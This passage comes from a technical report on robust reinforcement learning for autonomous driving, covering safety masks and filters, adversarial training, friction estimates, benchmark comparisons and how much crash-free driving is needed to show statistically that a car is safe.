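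| Method | Collisions per ten drives, no attack | With attack | Average speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 0.72 | 6.42 | 25.8 m/s |
| Observation-robust training | 2.18 | 1.58 | 31.7 m/s |
| Adversarial training with mask | 0 | 0 | 30.9 m/s |

The masked car was only about 2% slower than the one with observation-robust training. In a merging task it hadn't trained on, it merged successfully every time and was faster than all the others. The study didn't test the new policy without its mask, so it's unclear how much the mask contributed. The figures imply about 500 drives per condition, and even with no collisions in 500 drives, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

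The mask doesn't guarantee safety, because it never forbids keeping the current speed. If the car gets too close to a slower vehicle, RSS requires it to brake, but the mask only stops it from accelerating. If another car is close behind, the mask forbids braking too. The policy therefore has to learn to avoid these situations. The paper's abstract says the mask guarantees collision safety, but its conclusion leaves theoretical guarantees to future research.

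It's also unclear whether the mask received the correct or the altered distances during the attacks. If it received the correct ones, the test doesn't show what happens when the mask receives wrong distances.

The team then tested the policies on a small, slow vehicle in an empty space of 8 by 8 metres. Each test lasted about five seconds, and the attack began halfway through. All five masked policies kept driving straight, while at least some policies from each of the other methods turned. This shows that the masked policies resisted the attack, but not that they could avoid a collision, because there was nothing to hit. In the paper's example, the masked policy chose to accelerate with a probability of practically 100%, with and without the attack, so a policy that always accelerated would also have passed.

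A policy that trains with a filter may come to rely on it. In simulated navigation among obstacles, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter performed much worse without it, while one trained with both a filter and a safety term in its reward still reached its goal. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) also uses barrier functions to guide the training of driving policies for connected vehicles.

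### A robust controller with a bounded correction

Instead of checking whether each learned action is safe, designers can limit how far it may depart from the action of a trusted controller. Lelkó, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion*, developed such a system at the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI. A learned policy and an H-infinity controller each propose a steering angle, and each also has a target speed. The car then carries out

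robust controller's command + correction

A supervisor selects the correction that brings the command closest to the learned policy's output. In the experiments, the correction could be at most 0.25 radians (14°) of steering and 0.3 m/s of speed. The team designs the robust controller to tolerate any steering correction within this limit, treating it as an outside disturbance. The policy can therefore be any neural network, and designers can retrain it without redesigning the controller.

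A wide limit gives the policy more freedom but requires a more cautious controller. If the limit is narrow, the car drives much as it would under the robust controller alone and loses most of the benefit of learning.

The supervisor also predicts the car's path and adjusts the correction to keep the car close enough to the centre of the track. H-infinity control alone doesn't ensure this, because it limits the total energy of the error, not the largest distance from the centre. If no correction can keep the car close enough, for example because it has already left the track, the supervisor uses the robust controller's steering and slows the car as much as possible.

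In simulation, the learned policy exceeded the permitted distance from the centre three times when it drove alone, but never with the supervisor. The supervisor increased the lap time by about 4%, from 59.95 to 62.55 seconds. On a one-tenth-scale model car, the policy alone left the track on its second lap, while the supervised car completed both laps but took 9.5% longer. Two laps are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the track had no other vehicles.

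The system also needs an accurate estimate of the available grip, because it calculates a safe speed for each bend from the largest sideways acceleration the tyres can provide. If it uses a dry-road estimate on ice, the robust controller itself will enter the bend too fast.

### A learned filter on a full-sized car

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making friction an input to the filter. The researchers trained one neural network to estimate V for many track shapes, friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and different strengths of disturbance. The car can then use a larger safe set on a dry road than on a wet one without retraining the network.

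At each step, the filter compares 129 possible commands, including the driver's own. It rejects any that would let V fall too fast and picks the remaining one closest to the driver's command. If none remain, a learned recovery policy takes over.

In simulation, the filter kept the car on all 11 tracks it hadn't trained on, across the full range of friction. It intervened almost as rarely as filters trained for each track, and the car's speed was within 0.09 m/s of its speed with those filters. The team then put the filter on a full-sized car. A professional driver deliberately approached the edge of the course, and a conventional racing controller drove fast laps. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g.

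This is stronger evidence than a test on a model car, but it covers only a narrow set of conditions. The filter measures the margin from the car's centre of gravity, so the wheels on one side could cross the boundary without counting as a failure. The course had no traffic, and accelerations of 1 g require a surface with excellent grip. The filter's lowest friction coefficient is 0.4, which excludes ice and most packed snow. The driver was either a human or a conventional controller, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would work with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

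### When the road is slipperier than assumed

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds. A filter designed for a friction coefficient of at least 0.3 keeps a gap of 78 m, with 10 m for the delay and 68 m for braking. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 214 m to stop. If the filter starts braking at 78 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

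The filter could always assume a friction coefficient of 0.1, but it would then keep a distance of 214 m on a dry road, where 35 m is enough. Estimating friction while driving would avoid this, and the filter by Sahin and colleagues could use such an estimate. But they warn that a filter that assumes too much friction overestimates how many states are safe.

The roadside cameras that Ojala and Alamikkotervo tested estimated the friction coefficient with an average error of about 0.11. If the estimate is 0.3, a filter that allows for an error of this size should use 0.19 and keep a distance of 117 m. That distance is still too short if the road is icy and the true coefficient is 0.1. Since 0.11 is an average, larger errors will occur.

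### Errors in the filter and its sensors

Errors in a learned V matter most at the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to intervene. If the network overestimates V by 5 m, the car in the example brakes 5 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s, even if the friction assumption is correct. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) warns that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to verify.

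Designers can require V to be at least 5 m instead of zero, but they need to know how large the errors can be. Statistical methods can estimate this from test cases, though their guarantees hold only with a certain probability and usually only for a fixed vehicle model. Sahin and colleagues have no such guarantee for their filter, which they describe as uncertified.

Wrong observations affect the filter as well as the policy. If the measured gap can be up to 2 m too long, the filter can add 2 m to the safe distance. But this margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle entirely. In fog, the filter can limit the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance it can see. If the car can see 60 m ahead, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.3, that limit is about 17 m/s. Like a policy, the filter can do this only if the car detects the fog.

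A filter also protects only against the dangers that its margin h measures. If h were the distance to the nearest vehicle, the filter would not have stopped Waymo's car from driving into the flooded road in San Antonio. To prevent that, designers would have to include deep water in h, and the car would have to recognise it.

### When no action is safe

A car can leave the safe set even when its filter works correctly, for instance when another driver cuts in or the road suddenly turns icy. From such a state, the worst permitted disturbance causes a failure whatever the car does, but that disturbance may not occur. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m is outside the set if the friction coefficient could be as low as 0.3, but on a dry road it can stop in about 25 m. It should therefore still brake as hard as possible, much as the recovery policy and SZTAKI's supervisor do.

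A filter should also never steer the car into a state with no permitted action. Designers can prevent this by requiring every permitted action to leave at least one permitted action for the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applies this property to groups of connected vehicles. However, the property isn't guaranteed to hold under disturbances outside the assumed set.

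### Overcaution

A filter that prepares for the worst behaviour of every other driver may make the car keep such large gaps that it holds up traffic or can't merge. Other drivers may also cut into these gaps, which makes the car slow down again.

One remedy is for the filter to count swerving, as well as braking, as a way to escape. At 20 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car needs 68 m to brake to a stop, but it can move sideways by a full lane in about 44 m. The filter can therefore allow shorter gaps when the next lane is free. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) develops safe distances for this purpose. The car must then also keep a safe distance from vehicles in the lane it may swerve into.

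Filters can also use what the car learns about other drivers. If a car in the next lane has shown no sign of moving over, the filter can allow a smaller gap than if that car were drifting towards the line. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a filter that did this was less cautious in simulated scenarios based on Waymo's driving data. But a driver who has shown no sign of moving over can still do so, which means the filter's safety also depends on how well the car predicts other people.

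## How strong is the evidence that these methods reduce failures?

In simulators, robust training often reduces failures under disturbances similar to those in training. There is much less evidence from real cars. The table lists the main driving studies. In results with an arrow, the first figure is for the comparison policy and the second is for the robust one.

| Study | Test setting | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in testing | What counted as failure | Result |
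|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | simulated empty road | adversary on the controls | new adversary, noise, changed vehicle | leaving the road | none, or fewer than with ordinary training |
| Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues | simulated snow | adversary on the controls, friction 0.6 | friction 0.5 | not reported | tracking error 0.42 → 0.34 m |
| Fan and colleagues | simulated left turn | altered observations | altered observations | collision | 31.8% → 12.8% |
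| Wei and colleagues | simulated left turn | up to five altered observations per run | same type | collision | 50.5% → 4.4% |
| He, Huang and Lv | simulated highway | altered observations | altered observations | collision | 6.42 → 0 per ten drives |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | simulator based on recorded traffic | varied traffic | recorded traffic | collision | 15 in 1,118 scenarios |
| Lu and colleagues | replayed traffic | hardest 10% of scenes | hardest 1% of scenes | collision or leaving the road | 4.2% → 2.6% |
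| Zhou and colleagues | rebuilt disengagements | variations on up to five cases | 100 sudden cut-ins | collision | 42% → 6% |
| Lelkó and colleagues | one-tenth-scale car | corrections within a limit | none added | leaving the track | second lap → none in two laps |
| Sahin and colleagues | full-sized car, empty course | friction 0.4 to 2.0, bounded disturbances | driving fast or close to the edge | car's centre leaving the course | none |

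The results can't be ranked because the studies use different comparison policies. Fan and Wei compare their methods with the best earlier method they tested, while He, Huang and Lv's figure of 6.42 is for an ordinary policy.

Of the studies in the table that test a learned driving policy, only the snow study makes the road slippery, and it reports no collision rate. The three studies that alter observations use the same kind of disturbance in training and testing, so they provide little evidence of how the policies would cope with an unfamiliar one. Ma and colleagues tested unfamiliar disturbances, but with only one trained policy per method.

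### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who invent a method also choose its test tasks and tune its settings, so independent comparisons are valuable. These comparisons mostly use simple control tasks and simulated robots rather than cars.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with two adversarial ones. The adversarial algorithms were Pinto and colleagues' method and a version of it that trains against a population of adversaries. They tested all four in *safe-control-gym* (2021), a test suite that can disturb a simulated robot's actions, its observations or the forces on its body.

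In the main task, a cart had to balance a pole. The team trained each policy with no disturbances except those the adversaries caused, then tested it with random noise, sudden steps, short impulses and repeating waves. The adversarial methods did not consistently beat the ordinary ones. PPO did best when a constant force suddenly started acting on the cart, and kept the pole balanced almost perfectly up to about 5 newtons. All four methods coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or forces on the pole.

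The differences between the methods were often small. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), an earlier account of these experiments, found that the single adversary gave the best results under random noise on the actions. In the later paper, the population of adversaries did best under that noise.

The earlier account also describes a flaw in the scoring. The team divided each run's score by the run's length, so a policy that dropped the pole early could score higher than one that kept it up. Soft actor-critic sometimes benefited from this. A driving study would have the same problem if it averaged reward per second and ended each run at a crash.

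Glossop also tried PPO with a safety layer, a simple kind of safety filter. It performed poorly even without disturbances. The task limited both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the layer could enforce only one limit at a time.

### When robust training did help

In further tests, domain randomisation reduced errors enormously on the pole-balancing task. The table shows the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

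| Test | Ordinary PPO | Narrow randomisation | Wide randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Physical parameters × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.18 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 1.51 |

Training randomised only the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart, yet the policies also coped better with noise and taps. But randomisation had no obvious advantage on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path. The policy stopped improving early in training, possibly because the team had not found suitable randomisation ranges.

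*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also reports that the results depended on the task. Broad randomisation did not consistently beat narrow randomisation, even though the broad ranges overlapped with the test conditions and so exposed the policies to them during training.

Adversarial training did more to worsen performance without disturbances. At one adversary strength, Pinto and colleagues' method reduced the error under taps from 20.1 to 8.1 but raised the error without disturbances from 0.2 to 3.0. With an adversary one-fifth as strong, the policy did worse than ordinary PPO in both tests.

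Some of the apparent benefit of robust methods comes from the underlying algorithm. Glossop and colleagues tested a method that maximises CVaR and builds on soft actor-critic. When trained on the worst 10% of cases, it had an error of 5.7 under changed physical parameters, compared with 17.7 for ordinary PPO. The same method trained on the average of all cases had an error of 6.9, so most of the improvement over PPO did not come from focusing on the worst cases.

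### Does the 2022 finding still hold?

Newer benchmarks cover many more tasks. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated control tasks with standard ranges for the physical parameters, so researchers can test their methods under the same conditions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

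In Gu and colleagues' tests, ordinary policies got worse quickly under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, especially if they had been trained without noise. Robust methods also had weaknesses, and one lost much of its performance when gravity, wind or the robot's shape changed in the simulator. But the main experiments don't compare robust and ordinary methods directly, so they can't establish whether robust methods reduce failures.

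In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 disturbed conditions, using five training runs per algorithm and 20 test episodes per condition. They put the returns on a common scale, where 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference scores for each task.

Robust methods scored higher on average than non-robust methods at every level of disturbance, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, where robustness would matter most. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew.

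This lead partly reflects differences between the underlying algorithms, so Chen and colleagues also compared each robust method with the algorithm it was built on where they could. The gains below are for methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, as most driving policies do.

| Type of method | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the simulator, for example with random physics or an adversary's forces | 6.6 points | 3.8 to 9.6 |
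| Changing how the policy learns, for example by training on altered observations | 5.5 points | 2.8 to 8.3 |

The second figure may be too high because two of the methods it is based on trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the ordinary algorithm. Chen and colleagues kept these training lengths because the original studies had used them.

Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings gained less. The largest group of these, which learn a model of the environment, gained 2.5 points, with an interval that included zero.

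The 2022 finding therefore holds only in part. Robust methods now have a measurable advantage on average, at least when they train in a simulator, but the advantage still varies with the task and the disturbance. A method's intended purpose is also an unreliable guide to which disturbances it will handle well. For example, a method designed for wrong observations also did best under disturbed actions. When several disturbances acted at once, even the strongest methods scored less than half of what they scored without disturbances.

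A policy can also score highly and still be unsafe. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, two methods succeeded about 99.6% of the time. One stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84% of episodes, while the other, which used domain randomisation, never did.

The benchmark's only road vehicle is the car in a simple racing game. Its grip varies from 0.6 to 1.2 times the normal value. If the normal value corresponds to a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the most slippery track has a coefficient of 0.48. That is more grip than Hjort and colleagues measured on packed snow, so the benchmark provides little evidence about winter driving either.

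### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 500 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. After 200 such runs, it is 1.5%.

The lane-changing study's 500 runs of ten seconds at about 10 m/s cover roughly 50 km. If a policy completes them without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one per 17 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, roughly 50,000 times as far. The comparison is rough, because a simulated failure such as leaving an empty road might not correspond to a reported crash. Even so, a policy could complete such a test without a failure and still drive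 very badly.

By the same formula, a car would need to drive 3 × 829,000 km, or about 2.5 million km, without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than an average American driver. Deaths are much rarer, at a recent American rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, or one per 134 million km, so the car would need to drive about 400 million km without a death to show the same for deaths.

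Even a car that crashes half as often as a human driver has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 2.5 million km without a crash. A longer test can allow some crashes. An average driver would have 20 crashes over about 17 million km, so 12 or fewer would be good evidence that the car is safer. A car that crashes half as often as a human driver has about a 79% chance of passing this longer test.

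Safety is harder to show in bad weather because only the distance driven in that weather counts. Suppose human drivers crash ten times as often per kilometre on ice as they do overall. A car would then need to drive 250,000 km on ice without a crash to show that it is no worse than they are. If 1% of its driving is on ice, that takes 25 million km in total.

A simulator such as Gigaflow can supply the distance easily, but these kilometres establish only how often the car fails in the simulator.

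Comparing two policies also takes many runs when failures are rare. Researchers need about 23,500 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. Two hundred runs of each are more than enough to distinguish the 31.8% and 12.8% collision rates in the study by Fan and colleagues. Severe disturbances therefore reduce the number of runs needed, but they also make the experiments less like ordinary driving.

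Testing the same policy more also can't show that its training method is reliable. If one training run in five produces a dangerous policy, a team that trains only once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, however long it tests that policy.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find failures more quickly. A second policy controls the disturbances, much as the adversary does in adversarial training, but it earns more reward for causing a crash with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors.

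At each step, the search's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a crash also receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash.

For example, suppose sensor errors follow a normal distribution and are independent at each step. A crash could result from one error of four standard deviations or from ten successive errors of one standard deviation. The single large error carries a penalty of 4²/2 = 8 points, and the ten small ones carry a total penalty of 10 × 1²/2 = 5 points. The second sequence is about 20 times as likely, so it scores higher in the search. An adversary rewarded only for causing a crash would receive the same reward for either sequence.

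The result depends on the assumed probabilities. If a dirty lens makes errors persist, ten similar errors in a row are far more likely than calculated here. Adaptive stress testing gives designers examples of likely crashes, which they can use to improve the policy, but it doesn't estimate how often the car crashes.

### Why a collision rate under attack isn't a road collision rate

The collision rate on the road depends on how often each disturbance occurs as well as how dangerous it is:

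road collision rate = sum over all disturbances of (probability of the disturbance × collision rate under it)

A test with an adversary measures only the second factor, and only for the disturbances that the adversary picks. Collision rates of 12.8% or 4.4% under attack therefore don't mean that a car would crash in that share of turns on the road.

A policy that does better under attack can still crash more often on the road. Suppose policy A crashes in 10% of attacked drives and in one ordinary drive in 100,000, while policy B crashes in 30% of attacked drives and in one ordinary drive in a million. If conditions as bad as the attack arise in one drive in a million, A crashes about 10 times per million drives and B about 1.3 times. A therefore crashes nearly eight times as often as B on the road, even though it crashes a third as often under attack. Such a reversal is plausible because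 the ordinary policy in the study by Fan and colleagues did slightly better than the robust one when errors were small. An attack can still reveal a weakness that designers should fix.

### Turning a difficult test into a road estimate

Researchers can correct for the unnatural frequency of disturbances in a test by reweighting the results, a method called importance sampling. Each crash counts with the weight

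natural probability of the disturbances / probability of the disturbances in the test

For example, suppose a bend is icy once in 10,000 drives and a car crashes on it half the time when it is icy, and never when it is dry. The true collision rate is 0.005%. Researchers could make the bend icy in half of 1,000 simulated drives and would then see about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is

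250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

This estimate has a typical error of about 5%. Ordinary simulation would need about 6.7 million drives to reach the same precision, because icy bends would rarely come up.

Reweighting becomes difficult when a drive has many steps, because the weights for each step multiply. If the disturbance at each of 200 steps is twice as likely in the test as in nature, the drive's weight is (1/2)²⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁶⁰. A few drives with unusually large weights then dominate the estimate, which can be far from the true value.

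In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this by changing the traffic only at critical moments. The simulated drivers behave naturally the rest of the time, so those time steps don't affect the weight. If the test makes a dangerous manoeuvre 100 times as likely at each of two moments, the weight is 1/10,000, which is much easier to work with.

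The simulated drivers also have to learn when to make such a manoeuvre. No crash is possible in most steps, so the algorithm can learn almost nothing from them. Dense reinforcement learning removes these steps from the training data and joins up the remaining critical ones. Gigaflow also discards uneventful decisions, but it does this to train a better driving policy, while dense reinforcement learning produces a test for the car.

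Researchers tested a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They report that the method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. At the upper end, 25 km of testing would replace 2.5 million km of natural driving.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the natural probabilities used to calculate it. If ice is ten times as common as the researchers assume, the estimated rate of crashes on ice is ten times too low. A condition that never occurs in the test contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues concentrated on the behaviour of other vehicles, for which recorded traffic provides probabilities. Researchers would first have to collect data on how often combinations of fog, worn tyres and black ice occur.

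### From simulators to real cars

Most reinforcement learning research on driving has been done in simulation. In their 2023 survey, Hu and colleagues list two typical examples of robust reinforcement learning for driving, and both used simulators.

Model cars are a cheap intermediate step, but their physics differs from that of full-sized cars, which can make them a harder test of delay. If a one-tenth-scale car takes a one-tenth-scale bend at about 32% of the full-sized car's speed, it uses the same share of its grip as the full-sized car but gets through the bend in about a third of the time. A steering delay of 0.2 seconds on the model therefore has the same effect as a 0.63-second delay on the full-sized car.

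Wind also accelerates a scale model more than a full-sized car. If every dimension is a tenth of the original, the side area is a hundredth and the mass a thousandth. A crosswind of 15 m/s, which accelerates the full-sized car sideways at 0.36 m/s², would therefore accelerate the model at 3.6 m/s². The scale-model tests by Jalal Aghdasian, Lelkó, and He and their colleagues show that their software can run on physical hardware, but not how often a full-sized car would fail.

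Full-sized cars have driven under policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues from the driving company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane. The car learned on a 250 m stretch of road and was rewarded for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The study showed that learning in a real car was possible, but it did not test robustness to weather or low grip.

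The full-scale test by Sahin and colleagues comes closest to this report's subject, but it tested a learned filter rather than a learned driving policy, and the course had good grip.

Sensing may be the hardest part to transfer, because the size of a change in an image doesn't indicate how much harm it does. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-guided robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Strong blur altered the images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect. A driving policy that copes with large artificial changes to its camera images may therefore still fail in light fog.

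### What public fleets can tell us

Companies with large fleets have published little about how they train their driving software. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as part of Waymo's training, and Waymo researchers took part in the study by Lu and colleagues. Tesla has presented a learned simulator that it can use for reinforcement learning. Neither company appears to have disclosed how much this training contributes to the software on public roads, or whether the training includes adversaries or realistic icy conditions.

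Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to provide some evidence about its overall crash rate. Over the 170 million driverless miles (274 million km) that the company cites, average American drivers would have had about 330 police-reported crashes and caused about two deaths. With so few deaths expected, even a record without any would not prove with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. The figures for American drivers also cover motorways and country roads, while Waymo has mostly driven in cities, so a fair comparison needs human crash rates for the same streets.

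A fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, hand-written rules, remote staff and decisions to keep cars off the road in storms, as well as on how its software was trained. All of these have changed over 170 million miles of driving. To show that robust training contributed to the result, a company would have to publish crash rates for software with and without it, in otherwise similar conditions. No operator seems to have done this, so no public fleet safety figure can currently be credited to robust reinforcement learning.
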